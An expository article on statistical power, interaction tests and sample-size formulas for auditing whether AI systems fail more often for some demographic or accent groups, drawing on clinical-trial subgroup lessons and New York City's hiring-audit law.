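# Sample size and subgroup analysis in testing whether AI systems fail differently across demographic and language groups

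## What a group comparison measures, and what clinical trials learned about subgroups

An AI system can work well on average and still fail far more often for people of one sex, age, skin colour, dialect or language than for everyone else. To check for this, an auditor runs the system on cases from several groups and judges whether the failure rates differ by more than chance would produce. Medical researchers had already faced most of the statistical difficulties in making that judgment when they asked whether a treatment that works in a whole trial works equally well in men and women, or in mild and severe disease.

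Suppose an AI system answers a clinic's telephone and books appointments. In one month 10,000 callers ask for an appointment, and for 500 of them the system books the wrong slot or none at all. Its failure rate, meaning the share of relevant cases in which the system gives the wrong or harmful result, is 5%. The relevant cases are the calls in which someone wanted an appointment. Including misdialed calls would lower the rate without making the system any better. The callers can be divided into groups, where a group is any set of people or inputs that share a demographic trait, a language, a dialect or an accent. Of the 9,500 callers with the usual local accent, 380 (4%) didn't get the right appointment. Of the 500 with a different accent, 120 (24%) didn't. The gap, which is the difference between the two groups' failure rates, is 20 percentage points. It doesn't show in the 5% average because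 callers with the second accent make up only a twentieth of the total.

In practice nobody has those counts, because somebody must listen to each call to know whether it went wrong. Suppose an auditor can check 1,000 calls and picks them at random. About 950 will come from the first group and 50 from the second. If the failure rates in the sample match those for the whole month, the auditor will find 38 failures in the first group and 12 in the second. Another random sample of 1,000 would give different counts. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling alone. For a failure rate p measured on n cases, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.6 percentage points for the first group and 6.0 for the second.

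In *Interaction revisited*, Altman and Bland (2003) calculate the standard error of a gap by squaring the two groups' standard errors, adding them, and taking the square root. Here it is 6.1 points, and nearly all of that comes from the 50 calls, so checking another thousand from the first group would hardly help. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the observed gap gives a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 32 points. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap in 95% of repeated samples. The rule holds only if the two estimates come from different people, and Altman and Bland warn against using it to compare a subset with the whole it belongs to. The auditor should therefore compare the second accent with the first, not with the 5% average, which includes both.

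Dividing the gap by its standard error gives 3.3. If the two groups' true failure rates were equal, this ratio would be above 1.96 or below -1.96 in about 5% of samples. That 5% is the usual significance level, which is the chance, fixed in advance, of declaring a gap when none exists. Researchers often report a P value instead, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no true gap, and call the result significant when P is below 0.05.

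An auditor can also miss a gap that exists. Power is the chance that a test with a given sample size will detect a true gap of a given size. A test's detectable gap is the smallest true gap it would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. Suppose the auditor next checks 200 calls from each group, and the first group's failure rate is still 4%. The detectable gap at 80% power is then about 7 points. If the second group's true failure rate were 9%, more than double the first group's, nearly half of such audits would find no significant difference.

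### Treatment effects in subgroups

In a randomised trial, investigators assign people by chance to groups, called arms, that receive different treatments or a placebo. The difference in outcome between the arms is the treatment effect. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the guide to the main reporting standard for such trials, explains that random assignment balances the arms on everything that might affect the outcome, including things nobody thought to measure. It also lets investigators use probability theory to express how likely a difference is to be luck. Investigators generally choose the number of participants so that the whole trial has high power to detect a difference in one primary outcome that would matter to patients, and they rarely choose it to suit subgroup comparisons.

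They still analyse the subgroups. *Reporting of Subgroup Analyses in Clinical Trials* (Wang, Lagakos and colleagues, 2007) defines a subgroup analysis as any evaluation of treatment effects in patients defined by baseline characteristics, which are the characteristics they had when they entered the trial. Usually the question is whether the treatment effect varies with the characteristic. For example, in a trial of the cholesterol drug pravastatin in people who had survived a heart attack, investigators asked whether the drug's benefit depended on patients' LDL cholesterol at the start. Such a dependence is called an interaction. It is a difference between differences, calculated by subtracting the effect in one subgroup from the effect in the other.

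Testing a treatment separately in each subgroup and comparing the P values can suggest that its effect differs between subgroups when the estimated effects are nearly the same. *Interaction 2*, a short statistical note by Matthews and Altman from 1996, gives an example from a trial of steroids for pregnant women, meant to prevent breathing distress in their newborn babies. The investigators separated mothers with and without pre-eclampsia, a disorder of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Among mothers without it, 7.9% of babies in the steroid arm developed breathing distress, against 14.1% in the placebo arm (P = 0.021). Among mothers with it, the figures were 21.2% and 27.3% (P = 0.57). The reductions are practically the same, at 6.2 and 6.1 percentage points, but a reader who looked only at the P values would conclude that steroids help only when the mother has no pre-eclampsia. The second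 P value is large because only 66 of the 595 mothers had pre-eclampsia, too few to estimate the effect in that subgroup more than very roughly.

The right test divides the difference between the two effects by the standard error of that difference. Applying Altman and Bland's rule to the published counts gives a difference close to zero, with a standard error of about 11 points and a 95% interval extending about 21 points in either direction. The trial therefore provided no evidence that pre-eclampsia changes the effect of steroids, and almost no evidence that the effect is the same with and without it.

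Matthews and Altman add a case in which the effects in two subgroups look different, but the difference is well within what chance could produce. Vitamin D given to pregnant women raised the calcium in their babies' blood by 0.10 mmol/l among bottle-fed infants (P = 0.0006) and by 0.04 mmol/l among breast-fed infants (P = 0.40). The difference between these effects is 0.06 mmol/l, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.17 (P = 0.28).

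This was already well known when Wang and colleagues reviewed trials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from July 2005 to June 2006. Of 97 trials, 59 reported subgroup analyses, and only 16 of those 59 reported an interaction test for every subgroup analysis. Investigators in 15 trials claimed that the effect differed between subgroups, and four of those claims relied only on separate tests within each subgroup.

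### How often separate tests mislead

Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, measured this problem by simulating trials, so that they knew the true effects because they had set them. *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001), an earlier and longer account of the work, describes the design. The basic case had two treatment arms of equal size and two subgroups of equal size. The researchers chose the number of participants to give the trial between 50% and 95% power to detect its overall effect, and they ran all tests at the 5% level. In one set of runs the treatment worked equally well in both subgroups, and in another its effect differed between them by varying amounts. They repeated this for continuous, yes-or-no and survival-time outcomes, and also varied the sizes of the arms and subgroups.

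When there was no true difference between the subgroups, the interaction test gave a false positive in 5% of simulations, as it should. Testing each subgroup separately was more misleading. In the 2004 paper, 7% to 64% of simulations showed a significant effect in only one subgroup, depending on the characteristics of the trial.

A short calculation shows how the figure can get so high. Suppose a trial has equal numbers of men and women, and 80% power to detect an effect that is identical in both. Each sex makes up half the sample, so the standard error within each is √2 times larger and the power drops to about 51%. If investigators test men and women separately, about half the time exactly one of the two results will be significant, and they will report that the treatment works in only one sex.

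The interaction test avoids these false alarms but has low power. In a trial with 80% power for the overall effect, Brookes and colleagues found only 29% power for an interaction of the same size. The algebra in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* (Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues, 2013) shows why. Each subgroup has half the people, which doubles the variance of its estimated treatment effect. Subtracting one subgroup's effect from the other's adds the two variances, which doubles the variance again. The interaction therefore has four times the variance of the overall effect and twice its standard error, since the standard error is the square root of the variance. To bring the standard error back down, a trial needs four times as many people, which is the fourfold inflation that Brookes and colleagues report.

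"The same size" is a stricter condition than it sounds. If a treatment lowers some risk by 10 points overall, an interaction of the same size means a reduction of 15 points in one half of the patients and 5 in the other. Subtler differences cost much more, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the interaction:

| Interaction, compared with the overall effect | Effects in the two halves, if the overall effect is 10 points | Sample needed, compared with the original trial |
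|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 20 and 0 | the same |
| Equal | 15 and 5 | 4 times |
| Half as large | 12.5 and 7.5 | 16 times |
| One fifth as large | 11 and 9 | 100 times |

Simulations by Brookes and colleagues agree with this arithmetic for both large and small interactions. A trial had at least as much power to detect an interaction twice the size of the overall effect as to detect the overall effect itself. When the interaction was less than a fifth of the overall effect, the trial needed at least a hundred times as many patients to detect it with the same power. So a trial of ordinary size can show that a treatment works in one half of its patients and does nothing in the other, but it has very little chance of showing that the treatment works somewhat better in one half, which is more likely to be the case.

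All these figures assume two subgroups of equal size. In Reichmann and colleagues' formula, the variance of the interaction is proportional to 1/(s(1 − s)), where s is the smaller subgroup's share of the participants. Detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect takes 4 times the original sample when s is one half, 11 times when it is one tenth, and 21 times when it is one twentieth, which is the second accent's share of the clinic's callers.

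### Two lessons and one difference

A trial that admits a wide range of patients produces a widely applicable result, but it leaves few patients in any one subgroup. Investigators can set a quota for each subgroup and turn people away once it is full. Reichmann and colleagues found that quotas kept the power of the interaction test at the planned 80%, but they also point out that the participants may no longer resemble the population the treatment is for.

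Clinical trials also showed that examining many subgroups produces false findings, and that a proper interaction test does not always prevent them. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) describes a trial called ENOS, which gave glyceryl trinitrate, a drug that lowers blood pressure, to people who had just had a stroke. The drug made no significant difference among the 4,011 participants overall, but it roughly halved the odds of a worse outcome among the 271 who entered within six hours of their stroke. The researchers had defined this subgroup in advance, animal studies gave reason to expect that early treatment would work best, and the interaction test was significant (P = 0.031).

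It was also one of 15 subgroups, and 15 independent tests at the 5% level have a 54% chance of producing at least one false positive. A second trial then gave the drug to 1,149 people in ambulances. It found no significant effect, and the estimate was in the direction of harm. Bath and colleagues describe four more cases in which a promising subgroup led to a follow-up trial that failed or was never published. They chose their examples, so these five cases don't show how often such follow-ups fail, but they also say they know of no individual stroke trial in which following up such a subgroup succeeded.

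Both lessons apply to audits of AI systems, but the fourfold rule needs more care because trials and audits usually estimate different things. A trial estimates the effect of a treatment, which is already a difference between two groups, so testing whether that effect differs between men and women involves four groups: treated and untreated men, and treated and untreated women. An audit of one AI system usually has no treatment. The auditor compares the failure rates of two groups, and the gap between them corresponds to the overall treatment effect in a trial.

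Testing whether a new version of the booking system has narrowed the gap is also a test of an interaction, because it compares two gaps. If each version handles separate calls, the test again needs four times the sample. An engineer who finds a significant gap in the old version but no significant gap in the new one, and announces that the problem is fixed, repeats the steroid error.

Such a comparison also depends on whether it uses differences or ratios. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (2025) gives an example of a risk factor that adds 5 percentage points to the risk in each of two categories of people, which doubles the risk in one and raises it by a third in the other. There is an interaction only if the effect is measured as a ratio. Likewise, if the clinic's new version cut the failure rates from 24% and 4% to 12% and 2%, the gap would shrink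 from 20 points to 10, but callers with the second accent would still fail six times as often.

Audits also lack the random assignment that makes a trial's main result easy to interpret, because callers already have their accents. People with the second accent may call from noisier places or ask for more complicated bookings, and the 20-point gap includes any effect of those differences. Callers who didn't get an appointment are harmed whatever the cause, but the engineers still don't know whether to work on accents or on background noise.

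## Choosing the groups, the failure measure and the smallest gap that matters

The clinic's auditor could have got a different gap from the same calls by counting only callers who ended up with no appointment at all, or by dividing callers by age instead of accent. Someone who makes these choices after seeing the results can pick whichever version looks best. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, describe a similar worry about "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select the data or models that give the most favourable figures. The usual safeguard in clinical trials is to write the main decisions down before collecting any data, and auditors can do the same. The clinic's auditor might write:

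| Decision | The clinic's choice |
|---|---|
| Population | Everyone who phones for an appointment, at any hour |
| Failure | The wrong slot or no slot, among callers who asked for one |
| Groups | Accent, as callers describe it when asked |
| Reference group | Callers with the usual local accent |
| Gap that calls for action | 3 percentage points |

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, advise auditors to define the population before calculating a sample size. The population is normally everyone the system's decisions will affect, such as loan applicants in a lender's area. If auditors can't sample at random from that population, their conclusions apply only to the population they sampled. An auditor who listens only to weekday morning calls will miss callers who work in the mornings. Even a random sample of all calls leaves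 out people who stopped phoning because the system never understood them.

### Which cases count, and which error matters

The type of failure also determines which cases to count. Only ill patients can have a missed diagnosis, so the missed-diagnosis rate is the share of ill patients whom the system classifies as healthy. A face recognition system makes a false match when it identifies a passer-by who isn't on a watchlist as someone who is, so the false-match rate counts only people who aren't on the list.

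Using the wrong denominator can make a system's failure rates look different across groups when they are the same. Suppose a diagnostic system misses 20% of ill patients in each of two groups, but 10% of the first group and 5% of the second are ill. Dividing the missed cases by all patients gives rates of 2% and 1%, so the system appears to fail the first group twice as often.

Using the right denominator for a failure rate can require a larger sample. If 5% of patients are ill, a test on 1,000 patients from each group includes about 50 ill patients per group, and only they count toward the missed-diagnosis rate. Singh and colleagues report a smaller increase for a model that predicts people's incomes from US census survey data. Comparing how often the model found the true high earners in each group took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing how often it predicted a high income.

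Which error matters most depends on what people do with the system's output. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) discuss three uses of risk scores in hospitals, though their experiments use only simulated patients. When a score decides who gets extra support after leaving hospital, a missed case means that a high-risk patient goes home without help, while a false alarm mostly wastes staff time, so they prioritise the missed-case rate. They do the same for alerts about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which delay can be fatal, but they compare groups at a fixed alarm rate. Otherwise a system could miss fewer cases simply by raising more alarms, and staff who get too many false alarms start to ignore the real ones. For scores that predict death in intensive care, false alarms are more harmful than missed cases, because doctors may start conversations about ending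 treatment with the families of patients who would have survived.

The auditor also needs a reliable way to tell who was really ill. Roy and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, which found that a widely used algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill White patients because it used the cost of care to measure need. An auditor who also used cost to measure need would probably have missed the problem. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, can mislead an auditor in a similar way. Another study cited by Roy and colleagues found that dangerously low oxygen despite a normal reading was three times as frequent in Black patients as in White patients. An audit that relied on those readings to identify ill patients would leave out many of the cases that were most important to include.

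### How large a gap calls for action

Failure rates of 1% and 2% differ by one percentage point, as do rates of 20% and 21%. In both comparisons, the second group has 100 more failures per 10,000 relevant cases, but the ratio of the two rates is 2 in the first comparison and 1.05 in the second. The absolute gap is the better guide to how much harm would disappear if the system served both groups equally well. With the ratio, an auditor can notice a rare failure that falls mainly on one group and that they might dismiss if they looked only at percentage points.

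A ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts failures or successes. If two groups have failure rates of 1% and 2%, the second rate is twice as high as the first. Their success rates are 99% and 98%, a ratio of 0.99, which looks nearly equal. The absolute gap is one percentage point either way. It is safest to publish both groups' rates, so that readers can calculate either measure, and to write down in advance which measure will decide the result.

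Many auditors never state how large a gap would matter. *Beyond "Biased or Not"* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026) discusses a study of software that detects how students manage their own learning. The study's researchers reported that one detector worked "somewhat" better for Hispanic and Latino students than for white students. The scores were 0.81 and 0.80 on a common accuracy measure, and only 18 of the 72 students were Hispanic or Latino. Choi and colleagues ask how large a difference must be before anyone should act on it. They argue that no educational algorithm is entirely free of bias, so auditors should estimate how large the bias is instead of declaring it present or absent.

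The clinic can set the smallest gap that matters by counting lost bookings. About 500 callers a month have the second accent, so each point of the gap means about five more lost bookings a month. If the managers agree that 15 extra lost bookings a month would justify the cost of repairs, the smallest gap that matters is 3 points. The audit of 200 calls per group described earlier would be much too small, because it can reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more.

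Singh and colleagues suggest starting instead from the gap that existed before the system arrived. If human receptionists already lose bookings 2 points more often for the second accent, the auditor can set 2 points as the tolerated gap and test whether the system exceeds it. This is a fair way to decide whether the system has made things worse, but a poor way to decide whether the service is good enough, because it builds the old disparity into the standard.

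The plan should also say which conclusion will stand if there is too little data to decide. Singh and colleagues recommend that outside auditors assume the gap is within tolerance unless the data show otherwise. A developer that wants to show its system is acceptable should assume the opposite, because otherwise it could pass its own test by collecting hardly any data.

### Who belongs to which group

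For most traits the best label is the one people give themselves, but many organisations never ask for it, and some people decline to answer. The auditor may then have to infer ethnicity from a surname, or language from a neighbourhood. The best label also depends on how the system could fail. A telephone system responds to the sound of a voice, so accent is likely to predict its failures better than ethnicity. For software that reads CVs, the applicant's name may matter more than accent or ethnicity.

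A broad category can hide a failing group, just as the clinic's 5% average hid the second accent. A single result for Arabic, for example, may come mostly from the written standard and show little about how the system handles spoken Moroccan Arabic. Finer categories can show these differences, but each contains fewer cases, so its estimated failure rate has a larger standard error. A reasonable compromise is to split a category only where there is a specific reason to expect different failure rates. In sepsis prediction, newborns are one such group. Roy and colleagues point out that newborns' normal vital signs differ sharply from those of adults, on whom developers mostly train such models.

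Collecting more labels can also harm the people labelled. Choi and colleagues warn that gathering more data on marginalised groups can mean more surveillance of them.

### What wrong labels do to a gap

Suppose the clinic doesn't ask callers about their accents, and software guesses each caller's group from their name and address. The software is right 85% of the time in both groups, and its errors are unrelated to whether the booking fails. Each group has 1,000 callers, and the true failure rates are 4% for the first accent and 24% for the second. The software's list of second-accent callers contains 850 who belong there and 150 who don't, so its failure rate is 0.85 × 24% + 0.15 × 4% = 21%. The other list has a failure rate of 0.85 × 4% + 0.15 × 24% = 7%. The observed gap is therefore 14 points, or 70% of the true 20. Because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the gap,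 the auditor needs about twice as many calls (1/0.7² ≈ 2).

That result depends on the groups being the same size. At the clinic, the software would wrongly put 15% of the 9,500 local-accent callers, or 1,425 people, on the second list, where they would far outnumber the 425 people correctly placed there. The next table keeps the same accuracy and true failure rates, and assumes the auditor checks an equal number of calls from each list.

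| Second group's share of callers | Share of its list that belongs there | Observed gap (true gap 20 points) | Calls needed, compared with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 14.0 points | 2.1 times |
| 20% | 59% | 10.9 points | 2.7 times |
| 10% | 39% | 7.3 points | 4.9 times |
| 5% | 23% | 4.4 points | 11 times |

A method that is "85% accurate" can hide most of a large gap if the group is small. The auditor can check for this by asking a random sample of people on each list which group they belong to. In the first row, dividing the observed 14-point gap by 0.7 recovers the true gap of 20 points. But the standard error must also be divided by 0.7, so the correction removes the bias without restoring any of the lost power.

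If errors in group labels are related to failure, the observed gap can be smaller or larger than the true one. For example, the callers whom the software labels correctly may be recent arrivals with stronger accents, whose calls fail more often than those of others in their group. The observed gap then shrinks less than it would if the errors were unrelated to failure, and could even exceed the true gap. Singh and colleagues leave label errors to future work, so an auditor who uses their formulas has to allow for them separately.

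### New York City's hiring law

Regulators sometimes make these choices for the auditor. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law's main requirements are that employers commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates that they use the software.

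The audit compares groups by race or ethnicity, by sex, and by the two combined. Its main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If a tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Gerchick and colleagues object to using the median because employers set their own cut-offs. Two groups could have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top tenth, and employers may interview only applicants in the top tenth.

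A selection rate measures how often applicants are selected, not how often the tool is wrong. The auditor can calculate it without finding out which applicants would have done the job well, which makes the audit much cheaper, but a low impact ratio alone doesn't prove that the tool made mistakes. The law also doesn't set a minimum impact ratio that a tool must meet.

Most readers take their threshold for a gap that matters from the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as evidence if it is based on few people and isn't statistically significant. The guidelines also allow that a ratio above 0.8 may count if the difference is statistically significant and matters in practice.

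When groups are small, a tool can fail the four-fifths rule by chance. If it selects people at random from two groups of 20, giving each person a 50% chance, one group's selection rate will be less than 0.8 times the other's about 46% of the time. With large groups, a tool can pass despite a real difference. If it selects 50% of 10,000 men and 41% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82 and the tool passes, although it selected 900 fewer women and chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

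### The 2% exclusion

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) allows an auditor to leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the exclusion and still publish the category's number of applicants and their selection or scoring rate, according to JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules*.

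The argument for the exclusion is that ratios for tiny groups are mostly noise. The same summary notes that the example tables in the city's rule include groups of four people, in which one decision changes the selection rate by 25 points. A tiny group can also distort the other groups' ratios, because the group with the highest selection rate becomes the reference. If a tool selects three of the four people in one category, and that 75% is the highest rate, any group with a 50% selection rate gets an impact ratio of 0.67.

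But the exclusion tends to remove the groups about which least is known. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits frequently omitted impact ratios for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, and for American Indians and Alaska Natives. The threshold is also based on a group's share of applicants, although precision depends on the number of people. An auditor may leave out a category with 1.9% of 100,000 applicants, even though 1,900 people are enough to estimate a selection rate with a standard error of about one percentage point. The same auditor must include a category with 3% of 200 applicants, which is only six people. A minimum count would protect against noise while still requiring large employers to report on small minorities.

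### Compliance and current status

Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit published from July 2023 to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. The other companies did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software.

Auditors disagreed about which groups were eligible to be the reference group. No impact ratio should exceed 1 if the reference is the group with the highest selection rate, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did, usually because of this disagreement. Some audits used test data instead of records of real applicants, and at least one generated its applicants' scores at random.

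Missing labels were a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change each ratio by assigning all the unknown applicants to one group, first as if the tool had rejected them all and then as if it had selected them all. In the example above, counting 20 applicants of unknown sex as women would put the women's selection rate between 40/120 and 60/120, and their impact ratio between 0.67 and 1. If all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is an extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they distributed the unknown applicants in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

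A December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. City officials had reviewed 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same set. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since become more aggressive in general, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), November advice to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, which recommends that companies list the automated employment tools they use.

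The four-fifths rule is at greater risk of being withdrawn. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the rule, reflect an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, dispute this and argue that the opinion relies heavily on a solo concurrence by a Supreme Court justice. The EEOC has nevertheless sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. The agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but it had apparently not issued a final rule by early December.

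Rescission wouldn't repeal Title VII or Local Law 144. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) stresses that employers could still be liable for disparate impact, where a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. That may change, as Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a disparate impact case is heading to the Supreme Court.

Another federal proposal more directly affects the city's Local Law 144, which takes its race and sex categories from the workforce report that the EEOC requires large employers to file each year. In July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending that requirement (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years*). If the proposal becomes final, the city's rules will define their groups using a report that employers no longer have to file.

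## Computing how many cases each group needs

The clinic's audit of 200 calls per group is too small to detect the 3-point gap its managers care about. The number of calls needed depends on the two failure rates the auditor expects, the significance level and the power. The formula for that number follows from the standard error.

### The two-group formula

Suppose the auditor checks n cases from each group, and the true failure rates are p₁ and p₂. Squaring the two groups' standard errors, adding them and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap:

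√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

At the 5% significance level, the auditor declares a gap when the observed gap is larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall short about half the time, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The true gap must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

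n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 is the square of the unrounded value of 2.80. For failure rates of 10% and 15%, the sum in brackets is 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175 and the squared gap is 0.0025, so the auditor needs 683 cases from each group.

| True failure rates | Gap | Cases needed per group | Failures to expect in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 5 points | 683 | 68 and 102 |
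| 4% and 7% | 3 points | 903 | 36 and 63 |
| 10% and 12% | 2 points | about 3,840 | 384 and 461 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.1 points | about 23,500 | 24 and 47 |

The squared gap in the denominator affects the sample size most. Going from a 5-point gap to a 2-point gap multiplies the required sample by 5.6. In the last row, where one group fails twice as often as the other, the auditor needs 47,000 cases and expects only about 70 of them to be failures.

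The second row of the table applies to the clinic. At 500 calls a month from speakers with the second accent, the auditor would need nearly two months to collect 903 calls. Raising the power to 90% would replace 7.85 with 10.5 and increase every sample size in the table by about a third.

The auditor has to guess the failure rates before measuring them, and a wrong guess changes the number of cases needed. If the rates turn out to be 20% and 25% instead of 10% and 15%, the gap is still 5 points, but the audit needs 1,091 cases per group. Singh and colleagues suggest taking the rates from the developer's training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study. They warn that using a pilot to set the size of the main study can bias the final estimate, and recommend a method of pooling the two studies that avoids this. An auditor with no idea of the rates can assume they are close to 50%, where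 the variance is highest. A 5-point gap then requires about 1,570 cases per group, the most it can require.

### Tolerated gaps and unequal samples

The tutorial by Singh and colleagues gives a more general formula for the total number of people in both groups:

N = 7.85 × [σ₁²/s + σ₂²/(1 − s)] / (τ − T)²

Here s is the share of the sample from the first group, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the chosen measure in the two groups, τ is the true gap the auditor expects, and T is the gap the auditor will tolerate. N is twice the n of the earlier formula when T is zero, s is one half, and the measure is a simple failure rate.

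Tolerating a gap means an audit needs many more cases, because it has to detect a smaller difference: the amount by which the true gap exceeds the tolerated one. If the clinic's auditor tolerates the 2-point gap that human receptionists already produced, and the true gap is 3 points, the audit has to detect an excess of 1 point. That takes about 8,100 calls per group, instead of the 903 needed if no gap is tolerated.

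The formula is slightly cautious. The auditor is testing for a gap in only one direction, against the group they expect to be worse off, but the formula uses 1.96, the value for a test in both directions. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 2.5%. An auditor who accepts 5% can use 1.645 instead and check about a fifth fewer cases.

The best split between the groups is in proportion to their standard deviations. For failure rates of 4% and 7%, the standard deviations are 0.196 and 0.255, so 43% of the calls should come from the first group and 57% from the second. The audit then needs 1,775 calls in total, compared with 1,805 for an equal split. Since the standard deviations of two failure rates are usually similar, an equal split is nearly always good enough, however unequal the groups are in the population.

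Sometimes the smaller group has too few cases to make up half the sample. The auditor can then check more calls from the larger group, but this helps only up to a point. With 700 calls from the second accent, the clinic's auditor would need about 1,770 from the first to reach 80% power. With 600, the auditor would need about 6,200. With fewer than 568, no number of calls from the first accent would be enough.

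### From relevant cases to people tested

All the sample sizes in the table count relevant cases. If the failure is a missed diagnosis and one person in ten is ill, getting 683 relevant cases per group requires testing about 6,830 people per group. If the illness is half as common in the second group, that group needs 13,660 people. Singh and colleagues account for this by dividing the variance by the share of people who count as relevant cases. In the table below, P is the share of people in the group who have the condition and q is the share whom the system flags as having it. The last row follows from the same reasoning.

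| Measure | Relevant cases | Variance per person tested |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged, q | Everyone | q(1 − q) |
| Missed-case rate, m | People with the condition | m(1 − m)/P |
| False-alarm rate, f | People without the condition | f(1 − f)/(1 − P) |
| Share of flags that are wrong, w | People whom the system flags | w(1 − w)/q |

The true-positive rate is the share of people with the condition whom the system finds. This rate and the missed-case rate add up to 100%, so they have the same variance.

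If old medical records show who was ill, an auditor may be able to avoid testing so many healthy people by running the system only on 683 ill patients drawn from each group. This works only if doctors were equally good at finding the illness in both groups. Otherwise one group's records will contain mainly the obvious cases, which the system is also more likely to catch.

In the tutorial's census example, comparing true-positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing predictions. The audit compared white people with Black or African American people, who made up 7% of the data. The model predicted an income above $50,000 for 44% of the first group and 35% of the second, and detecting that 9-point gap requires 855 people in total. The true-positive rates were 79% and 68%, and detecting that gap requires 1,379. An 11-point gap is easier to detect than a 9-point gap, so if the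 two gaps were the same size, the ratio would be higher, at about 2.3.

The same model had a gap of only 0.3 points in how often its predictions of a low income were correct. An audit would need 846,671 people to detect it. Few auditors would care about a gap that small, which is a good reason to choose the smallest gap that matters before calculating anything. Singh and colleagues use the gap the model happened to show, which is fine for illustrating a formula but would be a mistake in a real plan.

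### Rare failures

If a system makes no errors on a group, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the failure rate is certainly zero. The auditor can use the rule of three instead. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

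NIST (2015), the US standards agency, lists Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything Allright?* among the main papers on the rule. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that didn't occur in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, points out that it also works within subgroups defined by age or gender, where n is the number of people in the subgroup. If a clinic's auditor finds no failures in 50 calls from people with the second accent, the true failure rate for that accent could still be about 6%, higher than the 4% for the usual local accent.

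The rule also gives a minimum sample size. An auditor who wants to show that a group's failure rate is below 0.1% needs at least 3,000 cases without a failure. But a system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the threshold, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure. One failure raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a realistic plan should include enough cases to allow for a few failures.

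To estimate a rare failure rate, rather than only put a limit on it, the auditor needs to observe some failures. With 30 failures, the standard error is about 1/√30, or 18%, of the rate, and a 90% confidence interval extends about 30% of the rate in either direction. The international standard for testing biometric systems, in its British edition (BSI, 2006), covers this "rule of 30" alongside the rule of three in its annex on test size. At a failure rate of 0.1%, observing 30 failures takes about 30,000 cases per group.

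### When the fourfold rule applies

The gap between groups in a single system corresponds to a trial's overall effect, so none of these sample sizes includes the fourfold increase that trials need to test an interaction. If an auditor checks N cases, half from each group, and outcomes in each group have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the gap is σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) and its standard error is 2σ/√N. The overall effect in a trial with N participants and two equal arms has the same standard error.

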